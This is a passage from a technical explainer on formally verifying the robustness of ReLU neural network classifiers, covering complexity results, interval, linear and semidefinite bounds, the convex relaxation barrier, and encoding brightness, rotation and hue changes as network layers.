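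The claim was right, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). Katz and colleagues had proposed the adversarial input as the solution to check, but they didn't show that its real-number values could always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which a linear program can check quickly. It follows that verification is fast if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has.

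To show that the problem is hard, both proofs turn a logic puzzle (3SAT) into a network. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and small groups of units compute "and", "or" and "not". The network can reach a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Inputs can also be fractions, however, and the units that Katz and colleagues had added to exclude fractions let all of them through. Sälzer and Lange's replacement computes

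ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. They also show that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not eliminate the contrived-looking hard cases built from logic puzzles. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. He proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no sound and complete verifier has an average running time that stays polynomial for every starting network. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

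### Fewer inputs, fewer cases

In these hardness proofs, the number of inputs grows with the size of the puzzle. A brightness neighborhood has only one parameter, which makes verification easier up to a point.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyze a simple exact method that lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. With one input δ, it works like this:

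1. Every sum in the first hidden layer has the form αδ + β. It changes sign at δ = −β/α, so cut the range of δ there.
2. Within each piece, all first-layer outputs are linear in δ, and therefore so are the sums in the second layer. Cut each piece again wherever one of those changes sign.
3. Continue to the last hidden layer. The score difference for each wrong class is now a straight line on every piece, so its smallest value is at an end of the piece.

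In the one-pixel example, the only cut inside the range is at x′ = 0.5. The margin is 0.25 at x′ = 0, 0.5 and 1, and it is linear between these points, so three evaluations prove robustness.

For d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n units, the running time grows like n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial in the size of the problem. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the first factor is 100² = 10,000 for one input and 100⁶, or a trillion, for three. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it has more than 12,000 digits. Exact verification is therefore feasible in principle for a shallow network with one or two features. This analysis applies to feature functions that change a given image along straight segments, such as brightness, but not to rotation.

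The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. A layer with two ReLUs can compute 2·ReLU(t) − 4·ReLU(t − ½), which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length. Each such layer doubles the number of pieces, so 30 layers produce about a billion pieces from 60 units. Froese and colleagues prove that if the number of layers is unlimited, deciding whether any input gives a positive output is NP-hard even for networks with one input variable. They also show that no exact method can be much faster in the worst case than listing the regions, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time.

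Real networks often have far fewer regions than the formula allows. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a tool for proving that neural controllers are stable, lists regions exactly for systems with few inputs, such as a pendulum balanced upright. This is easier because most units affect only a small part of the input space. Image classifiers are usually much wider and deeper than controllers, so their verifiers mostly compute bounds instead.

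### Interval bounds

According to De Palma, interval bound propagation requires the least computation of any incomplete method. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For the highest possible sum, it does the opposite. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with 0.

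For the one-pixel network, with x′ between 0 and 1:

| Unit | Sum z | Range of z | Range of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2x′ − 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 1 − 2x′ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| h₃ | 2x′ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The margin adds h₁ and subtracts h₂ and h₃, so the lower bound uses the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ and h₃:

1.25 + 0 − 1 − 2 = −1.75

This bound is sound, since the true margin of 0.25 lies above −1.75. But h₂ reaches 1 only when the pixel is black, and h₃ reaches 2 only when it is white. The ranges don't record that both units depend on the same pixel. The verifier can't prove robustness from a negative bound, and it can't find a misclassified input because none exists, so it answers "unknown".

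### Linear bounds and back-substitution

Linear bounds keep some of that record. The verifier encloses each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two numbers, and it keeps the lines as formulas until the end. CROWN and DeepPoly are well-known verifiers of this type.

If a unit's sum z is never negative, the ReLU changes nothing and the output is exactly z. If z is never positive, the output is exactly 0. The remaining case is a sum that ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u. The graph of the ReLU is then flat from l to 0 and rises from 0 to u. The line that joins its two ends lies above it:

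ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies below it:

ReLU(z) ≥ a·z

In the example, h₃ is exactly 2x′. The sum for h₂, 1 − 2x′, ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line for h₂ is ((1 − 2x′) + 1)/2 = 1 − x′. The lower line for h₁ is a(2x′ − 1), where a is still to be chosen.

The verifier now works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each unit that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. This is back-substitution, and here it gives:

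margin ≥ 1.25 + a(2x′ − 1) − (1 − x′) − 2x′ = 0.25 − a + (2a − 1)x′

Part of h₃'s dependence on x′ has canceled against h₂'s, which could not happen with intervals. The remaining expression is linear in x′, so its minimum is at one end. The expression equals 0.25 − a at x′ = 0 and a − 0.75 at x′ = 1. The smaller of these values is largest when they are equal, at a = 0.5, which gives a bound of −0.25.

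That is much better than −1.75 but still negative, so the answer is again "unknown". Other slopes do worse. For example, a = 0 and a = 1 both give −0.75. Salman and colleagues note that some older verifiers, such as Fast-Lin, always make the lower line parallel to the upper one, and that CROWN and DeepPoly get better results by dropping this rule. In this example, though, the parallel line has the best slope.

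A linear program can use both lower edges, h₁ ≥ 0 and h₁ ≥ 2x′ − 1, at once. Together with the upper line, they form a triangle around the ReLU, the smallest convex shape that contains its graph. Mixed-integer programming gives the same triangle here when K = 1 and d can be a fraction. The triangle is still too loose to give a proof. At x′ = 0.5 it allows h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.5, although the real h₂ is 0, and these values give a margin of 1.25 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.25.

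In a deeper network, back-substitution continues layer by layer until only the inputs are left. The verifier needs the range l to u of a unit's sum before it can draw that unit's lines, so it must first bound every earlier unit in the same way. Salman and colleagues point out that practical networks can have millions of units, and thus millions of these smaller problems, so each one has to take little computation.

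### Semidefinite and Lipschitz bounds

Semidefinite programming starts from another exact description of h = ReLU(z):

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h·(h − z) = 0

The last equation forces h to be either 0 or z. Because it multiplies unknowns together, the exact problem is still NP-hard. The relaxation treats each product as a new variable and requires only that the matrix of these products be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products would be. In effect, the constraints now have to hold only on average over a mixture of inputs.

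In its basic form, this relaxation cannot prove the one-pixel network robust. A mixture that is half x′ = 0 and half x′ = 1, with the correct values for h₂ and h₃ but h₁ = 0 in both halves, has an average margin of −0.25. The constraints hold on average even though the real h₁ is 1 at x′ = 1. Semidefinite bounds can be tighter than linear ones on other networks, but they take a lot of computation. Meng and colleagues give a running time of up to n⁶ for n hidden units with standard solvers, so doubling the number of units can multiply the running time by 64.

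A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the margin can change. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every point of the neighborhood is within r of a point c, then the margin is at least M(c) − L·r throughout the neighborhood. Each unit in the example changes at most twice as fast as x′, so L = 6 is a safe choice. With c in the middle of the range, the lower bound is 0.25 − 6 · 0.5 = −2.75, which is worse than the bound from intervals. The margin is actually constant, so its exact Lipschitz constant is 0, which would prove robustness. But Froese and colleagues prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer. De Palma considers Lipschitz bounds most effective for neighborhoods measured in ℓ₂ distance.

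### Passing on the third answer

A program that calls a verifier many times needs a rule for handling "unknown". When a verifier checks nine wrong classes separately, the overall answer is "not robust" if any check returns "not robust", "robust" if all nine prove robustness, and "unknown" otherwise. In a search for the largest certifiable diameter, an "unknown" at 0.2 doesn't lower the upper end of the bracket, because only a real adversarial example can do that. If a verifier proves a network robust on 60 of 100 test images, disproves robustness on 15 and leaves 25 undecided, the network is robust on between 60 and 85 of them.

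De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban show what happens when a program drops the third answer. They explain a classification by finding a set of inputs that, if left unchanged, guarantee the same class however the other inputs vary within a distance ε. (Their "features" are single input numbers, such as pixel values, not the outputs of a feature function.) The usual method goes through the inputs in order. For each one, it uses the verifier to check whether the class stays the same when that input varies together with all the inputs already cleared. If the answer is "robust", the method clears this input too. Otherwise, it adds the input to the explanation and keeps it fixed from then on.

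Consider a small medical classifier with nine inputs. The verifier clears inputs 1 to 5 and 8, finds a counterexample for input 6, and runs out of time on inputs 7 and 9. The usual method therefore returns 6, 7 and 9 as the explanation. But only input 6 has been shown to matter, and inputs 7 and 9 may be irrelevant.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead keep three lists: inputs the verifier has cleared, inputs with a counterexample, and unknowns, which can still vary in later queries. When the verifier runs out of time on input 7, that input becomes an unknown. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. Input 8 can change lists without contradiction because the second method's query covers a larger neighborhood, in which input 7 can also vary. The new explanation has four inputs instead of three, but it separates 6, 8 and 9, which have counterexamples, from 7, which is unknown.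 The robustness proof covers only changes to inputs 1 to 5.

The distinction matters more as networks grow. On image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per query, the usual method ran for several hours per image without finding any counterexamples, so every pixel in those explanations was included because the verifier timed out. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban kept separate lists and left the unknowns free to vary, and they did find counterexamples on networks of this size. For one handwritten digit, the counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and pointed to a recognizable change in the digit's shape.

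## Why can a verifier fail on a network that is robust?

A verifier fails on a robust network when the error in its lower bound on the margin is at least as large as the smallest true margin. If the smallest margin is 3, the bound can be too low by 2.5 and the verifier still succeeds. If the smallest margin is 0.1, an error of 0.2 makes the verifier return "unknown".

Part of a verifier's error comes from replacing each ReLU with a looser shape, and part from bounding quantities separately when they depend on each other. A verifier may also enlarge a curved neighborhood to a convex set, and then it has to cover images that the feature function never produces. Exact verifiers avoid these errors, but they may run out of time or memory before reaching an answer.

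### How triangles lose precision

The one-pixel network from earlier has a true margin of 0.25, but the best bound with triangles around its ReLUs is −0.25. A unit needs a triangle only if its sum z ranges from some l below 0 to some u above 0. Researchers call these units unstable and all others stable.

The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −u·l/(u − l). For a range of −1 to 1, this height is 0.5, which accounts for the whole loss in the one-pixel network. For −2 to 2 it is 1, and for −0.1 to 2 it is only about 0.1. Enlarging the neighborhood therefore loosens the verifier's bounds in two ways, because more units become unstable and the triangles of the unstable units grow.

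Errors also pass from layer to layer, because loose triangles in earlier layers make the computed range of a later unit's sum too wide, which makes that unit's triangle too big. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a minimal example, a network that computes ReLU(t) − ReLU(t) with two identical units for t between −1 and 1. The output is always 0, but each unit has its own triangle, so at t = 0 the relaxation allows one unit to be 0.5 while the other is 0. The verifier can therefore prove only that the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

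If we multiply this difference by 4, feed it into another pair of identical units, and repeat, the true value stays at 0, but the computed range grows from ±2 after the first pair to ±4 after the second and ±1,024 after the tenth. With a factor of 2 instead of 4, the range would stay at ±1, and with a factor of 1 it would halve at every step. How much the bound loosens with depth therefore depends on how strongly the weights amplify errors from earlier layers.

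The verifier in this example does not use the fact that both units always have the same value. Salman and colleagues describe a more general form of this loss. When a verifier relaxes a layer, it uses a separate range for each unit's sum, so it must allow every combination of values within those ranges, including combinations that no input produces. Geometrically, it replaces the set of sums that can occur with a box around that set.

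The box can be much larger than the set of sums the units can actually produce. If the possible sums of n units fill a ball, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 units. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this geometric loss and distinguishes it from functional loss, which comes from the choice of linear bounds over whatever set the verifier uses. According to the paper's analysis, α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that searches for the best slopes, has the best possible linear bounds over a box, so all of its loss within a layer is geometric.

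An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds an ellipsoid to the box, but its axes must line up with the individual units. A layer's weights usually tilt the real set, and an upright ellipsoid around a thin, tilted set is far too wide in the thin direction. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape. On five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with neighborhoods measured in ℓ₂ distance, their method raised the share of images certified by 17% to 57.5% over the best previous methods. The network was robust on all the additional images, but the older verifiers had failed to certify them.

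### Scores that share a unit

A verifier can fail to prove robustness in its last step if it bounds each class's score separately. Suppose the cat score is 0.3 + h and the dog score is h, where h = ReLU(z) and z lies between −1 and 1. The margin is 0.3 for every input. With intervals, the cat score is at least 0.3 and the dog score is at most 1, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.7. With linear bounds and a lower slope of 0.5, the cat score is at least 0.3 + 0.5z and the dog score is at most 0.5 + 0.5z. This raises the bound to −0.2, which is still negative, and no other lower slope improves it.

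If the verifier subtracts the scores first, h cancels and the bound is exactly 0.3. This is why verifiers usually bound score differences. Doing so takes little extra computation, because the verifier can compute the ranges of the hidden units once and use them for every wrong class. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, handle the wrong classes this way in their fast method. A tool that reports a separate range for each score and leaves the comparison to the user loses the benefit of the cancellation.

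Subtracting first only helps with units that feed directly into the scores. In the network that computes ReLU(t) − ReLU(t), the two units are separate in the relaxation, so their outputs don't cancel even though they are always equal.

### Images between the images

The shape of the neighborhood can also make a verifier fail. Varying a feature such as rotation traces a curve through pixel space, and a verifier that uses linear bounds can prove in a single pass that the network is correct on the curve only if the network is also correct on the space the curve bends around. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass of such a verifier shows that the network classifies every image in a set S correctly, it also shows this for every image in the convex hull of S. The convex hull is the set of all pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of images in S, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. "One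 pass" means that each unit has a single range and a single pair of lines, which apply to all images in S.

The proof follows the verifier through the network:

1. The average of two images produces first-layer sums halfway between those of the two images. These sums lie within the ranges that the verifier computed, so its lines for the first-layer units are valid for the average as well.
2. The verifier derives the ranges of the next layer from linear functions of the pixels. The value of a linear function at an average lies between its values at the two images, so these ranges also cover the average. The same argument works for each further layer.
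3. At the end, the verifier has a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin and is positive at every image in S. It must then be positive at every average too.

The pass therefore fails if the hull contains even one image that the network classifies differently. If that image is outside the neighborhood, it is a spurious counterexample.

An example with two input numbers makes this concrete. Let the feature move the input along an arc of the unit circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with θ from −60° to 60°, and let the margin be

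M(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 0.8

A ReLU network can compute this, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the unit circle |x₁| + |x₂| is never less than 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 everywhere on the arc and the network is robust. But the ends of the arc are (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87), and at their midpoint, (0.5, 0), the margin is 0.5 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.3, so a single pass over the whole arc cannot succeed.

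Tighter triangles would not help. The four ReLUs all enter the margin with positive weights, so only their lower bounds matter, and the two lower edges of each triangle already match the ReLU exactly. The smallest margin over the hull is therefore −0.3, and even an exact verifier would report that value if run on the hull instead of the arc.

Each half of the arc is easier to verify. From 0° to 60°, neither x₁ nor x₂ is negative, so the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 on the whole hull of that half. A linear function reaches its minimum over a hull at one of the original points, here (1, 0), where the margin is 0.2. The other half is its mirror image, so its minimum is also 0.2. The verifier can therefore prove robustness in two passes, though not in one, as long as it uses the two hulls rather than looser boxes around them.

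How much this matters depends on the feature. An ε-ball is already convex, so its hull adds no images. Brightening follows a straight line until some pixel reaches 1, so up to that point the hull is the path itself. Rotation is the difficult case. Mohapatra and colleagues show two pictures of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. Even an ideal network would classify both pictures as 3 and the average as 8, so no single pass could prove that both pictures are classified correctly.

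In their experiments, a single pass without dividing the range certified rotations of 0.627 degrees on average for one MNIST network and only 0.008 degrees for the small CIFAR-10 network. The 46.24 and 10.65 degrees mentioned earlier came from dividing the range, so the networks were robust over much wider ranges than one pass could prove. The hull is one reason for this gap. Another is that a rotated pixel's value rises and falls sharply with the angle, and straight lines fit such a curve badly.

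Another of their experiments, on ten MNIST images, partly separates the two effects. The verifier bounded the rotated pixels on up to 20 small parts of the range, merged the results, and then made a single pass. This tightens the bounds on the pixels but doesn't change the hull. With 20 parts per pass, 0.3-degree passes certified a total of 50.24 degrees, while 3-degree passes certified 30. For 1.5-degree passes, the total stayed at 40 degrees when the number of parts rose from 10 to 20. Mohapatra and colleagues suggest that the hull theorem could explain why wide passes fail, although wider passes also make more units unstable.

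For a particular network, the theorem means that a verifier's failure over a wide range of angles is very weak evidence that the network isn't robust. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the verifier will succeed when the convex hull contains no misclassified points, because the triangle relaxation can still be too loose to prove robustness.

### Running out of time or memory

An exact verifier can fail only by stopping before it finishes, but this happens even with small networks. Salman and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver, with a time limit of 3,600 seconds, on a normally trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. At ε = 0.05, the network failed on 53.37% of the test images, and the solver proved it robust on about 6%. The solver left the remaining 41% undecided, so the network could be robust on all, some or none of them.

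Tighter relaxations have the same problem to a lesser degree. The best method of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues averaged 3,451 seconds per image on a network with nine layers of 200 units, compared with 5.6 seconds for DeepPoly. With a ten-minute limit, it would return "unknown" on many images that it could otherwise certify.

Semidefinite programming is more likely to run out of memory. Its matrix of products has a row and a column for every variable, so 10,000 units require at least 100 million entries. Chiu and colleagues consider such methods impractical beyond about that size, even with recent solvers and hardware. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix with the product of a narrow matrix and its transpose, which has only two columns' worth of unknowns. In their experiments, the running time then grew linearly with the size of the network instead of cubically.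 But the new problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only the best among nearby ones. The value of such a solution is not a valid lower bound, so the verifier has to prove separately that no better solution exists. Without that proof, it has to return "unknown" even if the value is correct.

### How far better triangles can go

Fast verifiers such as CROWN do not make full use of the triangles. Salman and colleagues tested whether a slower verifier could prove much more by solving the relaxed problem exactly. They solved separate linear programs for each hidden unit to find its best possible range, and then a final program for each wrong class. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

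They also proved that verifiers that work on the dual problem, a popular alternative, have the same limit. These verifiers assign a weight to violations of each of the network's equations and search for the weights that give the best lower bound. For ReLU networks, the best bound they can find equals the best bound from the triangles. The paper calls this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

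The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, as percentages of the test images. The last column gives the share on which the network is certainly robust but no verifier limited to triangles can prove it. This is the share left unproven using triangles minus the share left unproven by the exact solver.

| Training and ε | Failures found | Unproven by exact solver | Unproven with best triangles | Robust but unprovable with triangles |
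|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | at least 12.9% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | at least 27.2% |
| For certification, 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 2.8% |

The "adversarial" network was trained on images altered by a gradient attack, and the last network was trained to optimize a relaxed bound. The fast method of Wong and Kolter, used for comparison, left 35.11%, 71.34% and 18.32% unproven. The extra computation therefore reduced the unproven share by about 9 or 10 percentage points on the first two networks, but most of the gap between that share and the failures remained.

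A second experiment measured the largest certifiable ε for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, gradient attacks found their nearest adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the certified distance. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. Some of this gap may be due to the attacks, since a stronger attack could have found closer examples.

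The barrier limits the verification method, and how much it does so varies by network and image. If the best bound from the triangles is negative, no method using the same triangles over the same neighborhood can prove robustness in one pass, so it makes sense to stop trying. The network may still be robust. As the last row of the table shows, the barrier may hardly matter for a network whose training took the relaxation into account.

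Salman and colleagues assume a convex neighborhood. A feature such as rotation generally defines a non-convex one, and any precision the verifier loses by replacing it with its convex hull adds to these gaps.

### Looking behind the sum

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the barrier while still relaxing one unit at a time. Their relaxation relates a unit's output to the separate inputs that make up its sum z, rather than only to z as a triangle does, so it rules out more false combinations.

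For a unit that computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1. The triangle relaxation's upper bound is therefore h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this bound allows h = 0.5, although the real output is 0. The new relaxation has two upper bounds, h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂. Both hold because x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, and the second forces h = 0 at this point.

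Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the difference between the two upper bounds can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of inequalities can grow exponentially, but a verifier does not need to list them all. Given a solution of the current relaxation, it can find the most violated inequality in time proportional to the number of inputs, add it, and solve again.

They tried this on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that the network misclassified to begin with. These are the numbers of images certified on three of their seven networks:

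| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 259 | 359 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 307 | 373 |
| New inequalities, fast version | 279 | 392 | 390 |
| New inequalities, linear program | 429 | 528 | 398 |
| No adversarial example found | 842 | 911 | 482 |

On the first network, the new linear program certified 228 more images than the triangle relaxation did. The network was robust on all of these images, so the earlier failures came from the relaxation. The fast version also beat the full triangle relaxation on six of the seven networks, although it uses only one upper and one lower line per unit. Choosing one line well often improved the results more than using all three edges of the triangle.

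The last row counts the images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example. On the first network, these include 413 images that the best certification method could not certify, and the results do not show how many of them are robust. On the CIFAR-10 network there are only 84 such images, so better relaxations could certify at most 84 more.

### Relaxing whole layers at once

Relaxing several units together can also overcome the barrier. A joint relaxation of the two identical units in ReLU(t) − ReLU(t) includes the constraint that their outputs are equal, so it gives the correct answer of 0. In the comparison by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, kPoly, an existing method of this kind, certified 441 images on the first network, compared with 429 for their own method. Joint relaxations take considerably longer to compute, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron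 Relaxation* (2026) proposes jointly relaxing only a small subset of the units.

Suppose that computing time were no object and the verifier could relax every layer perfectly, using the convex hull of everything the layer can do. Mao and colleagues prove that even this is not enough. In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and the first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

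The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). The point u = (1, 1) is halfway between these outputs and would make the final result 0, but no input produces it. Whenever u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is at most 1, so the true minimum of the network is 1. But the convex hull of the first layer's outputs contains (1, 1), and a verifier that relaxes one layer at a time has no later constraint that could exclude it. Its lower bound is therefore at most 0. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, the network would be robust with a margin of 0.5, but the verifier's lower bound would be −0.5 or lower.

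The arc problem can also occur inside the network. The neighborhood here is a convex square, but the first layer bends it, and the relaxation fills in the bend. This can happen even with a single input number. As t goes from −1 to 1, the pair (ReLU(t + 1), ReLU(t)) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (2, 1). The straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through (1, 0.5), which the pair never reaches. So even a perfect layerwise relaxation can fail on a feature neighborhood with only one parameter δ.

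Mao and colleagues extend the result in two ways. First, they show that the error has no upper limit, either in absolute terms or relative to the true value. For any amount T, there is a network on which the bound is too low by at least T. The relative error matters more, because multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the absolute error by 1,000 without changing any classification. Second, they show that relaxing several layers jointly does not help if the number of layers is a fixed fraction of the total, such as 90%. Extra layers that pass their inputs along unchanged can always separate the two parts of the network that the verifier would have to consider together. Only a relaxation that covers all the layers at once is exact for every network. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

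One way to make the perfect layerwise relaxation exact is to rewrite the network. For every ReLU network and every convex neighborhood with flat sides, another network computes the same outputs there, and the relaxation bounds it exactly. The construction adds layers that cut off the output at its true minimum and maximum, so it requires knowing these bounds in advance and is useless for verification. But it proves that the difficulty lies partly in how a network computes its function, not only in the function. Rewriting does not always work for relaxations that use a triangle for each ReLU. Earlier work had shown that they cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. For the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), for example, the triangle gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1.

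The other condition is that the verifier divides the neighborhood into convex pieces that stay convex after every layer. In the single-input example, cutting at t = 0 is enough, because each piece then follows a straight line. Dividing also works with triangles, but it can take many more pieces, because the verifier may have to keep dividing until every unit is stable.

The theorem shows that each of these relaxations fails on at least one network. It doesn't estimate how common such networks are, and most networks used in practice may not be among them. When a layerwise verifier returns "unknown", the cause could be a bend of this kind or looser triangles, and the theorem gives no way to determine which.

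It also does not rule out relaxations that cover the whole network. Zhang and colleagues build on an exact convex formulation of the verification problem, which puts the products of all the network's variables into a single matrix. This formulation is NP-hard to solve even though it is convex, so they relax it. Their relaxation requires that no entry of the matrix be negative, a condition that ordinary semidefinite relaxations omit. The real products meet this condition because none of the variables can be negative. On 100 ReLU networks, the resulting bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases.

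## How is a feature function given to a verifier?

Most verifiers accept only boxes, which are neighborhoods where each input number has its own lower and upper limit. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen point out that such a verifier can still handle a feature. A program finds the range of values each pixel takes as δ varies and gives the verifier the box made of those ranges. The box contains every image in the feature neighborhood, so a certificate for the box also covers the feature neighborhood. But the box usually contains many other images.

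### What the box adds

Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.6, 0.4), and a network's margin is x₁ − x₂. Brightening the image by δ, where δ is between 0 and 0.3, gives (0.6 + δ, 0.4 + δ), so the margin is always 0.2. The box around these images lets x₁ vary from 0.6 to 0.9 and x₂ from 0.4 to 0.7 independently, so it also contains (0.6, 0.7), where the margin is −0.1. This point is a spurious counterexample because no brightness setting turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.7). Even an exact verifier would report it if given the box.

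In this example, the box proves robustness only for diameters below 0.2. The true threshold is 0.6, because x₁ stops at 1 when δ reaches 0.4, and x₂ reaches the same value at δ = 0.6. For a verifier that accepts only ε-balls around the original image, the limit falls to 0.1 because the ball also contains darker pixels.

If no pixel reaches 1, the box for a brightness diameter δ̄ is the ε-ball with ε = δ̄/2 around the half-brightened image. Certifying a brightness change of 0.2 with this box therefore requires the network to be robust to independent changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, changes of 0.01 were enough to lower the margin by 3.1.

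### The feature function as a first layer

Mohapatra and colleagues keep the connection between the pixels by writing the feature function as extra layers in front of the network. The enlarged network takes only δ as input, and the feature layer computes the pixels from it. For the two-pixel image, this layer has weights 1 and 1 and biases 0.6 and 0.4. The biases are the image's own pixel values, so each image needs its own feature layer.

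A verifier with linear bounds can now substitute backwards from the margin to δ:

x₁ − x₂ = (0.6 + δ) − (0.4 + δ) = 0.2

The two δ's cancel, and the verifier computes the exact answer. The new layer doesn't improve plain interval bounds, because interval arithmetic turns the range of δ into a separate range for each pixel, which recreates the box and gives 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 as before. Multiplying the feature layer's weights by those of the next layer before computing any ranges can avoid this, but only if no ReLU lies between the two layers.

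Clipping adds ReLUs to the feature layer, because clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). In the example, they are all stable until δ̄ exceeds 0.4. For a diameter of 0.5, the unit ReLU(δ − 0.4) is unstable, and its upper line is 0.2δ. The lower bound on the margin becomes 0.2 − 0.2δ, which is at least 0.1, the true minimum. In this example, linear bounds with a feature layer certify every diameter below 0.6, which is three times the limit with the box.

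A feature layer can have several inputs, such as a contrast change α and a brightness change β. Applying contrast and then brightness gives (1 + α) · x + β, which is linear in α and β because x is fixed. The reverse order gives (1 + α) · (x + β), which contains the product αβ. A layer of ReLUs cannot compute that product exactly, so the verifier would need a further relaxation for it. Mohapatra and colleagues allow the feature layer to use other functions, provided the verifier has linear bounds for them.

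### Hue as a sum of ReLUs

Shifting a pixel's hue looks less suited to a neural network layer, since the color goes around a wheel. But each of the three color values only rises, falls or stays level between whole-number positions on that wheel, and a sum of ReLUs can reproduce such a curve. For a hue position h′ between 0 and 6, the pure color is:

red = 1 − ReLU(h′ − 1) + ReLU(h′ − 2) + ReLU(h′ − 4) − ReLU(h′ − 5)

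green = ReLU(h′) − ReLU(h′ − 1) − ReLU(h′ − 3) + ReLU(h′ − 4)

blue = ReLU(h′ − 2) − ReLU(h′ − 3) − ReLU(h′ − 5) + ReLU(h′ − 6)

Each ReLU adds one bend. The red value starts at 1, falls to 0 between h′ = 1 and h′ = 2, stays there until h′ = 4, then rises back to 1 at h′ = 5 and levels off. The layer multiplies each color value by the pixel's color strength d and adds the pixel's lowest channel value m, as in the earlier hue formula. For the muted red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), the green value is 0.2 + 0.6δ until δ reaches 1.

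The sums are correct only up to h′ = 6. Beyond that, they keep green at 0, although the real color turns from red toward yellow. A pixel whose hue passes the end of the wheel within the range therefore needs additional ReLUs.

Saturation needs only the two ReLUs of a clip. Lightness also needs the tent-shaped factor 1 − |2l′ − 1|, which equals ReLU(2l′) − 2·ReLU(2l′ − 1) + ReLU(2l′ − 2). The formula that Mohapatra and colleagues print for this factor computes 1 minus the tent, so it gives 1 for black instead of 0. A verifier with the wrong layer would certify the wrong images, but testing a layer rebuilt from the paper on a few pixels can catch the error.

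The hue layer is exact for a pixel whose hue range contains no bend. If a photograph's hues are spread evenly around the wheel, a range of 0.35 contains a bend for about 35% of the pixels, and a range of 1 contains one for every pixel. The verifier has to relax the unstable ReLUs at these bends before it reaches the original network.

### How much the color layers gain

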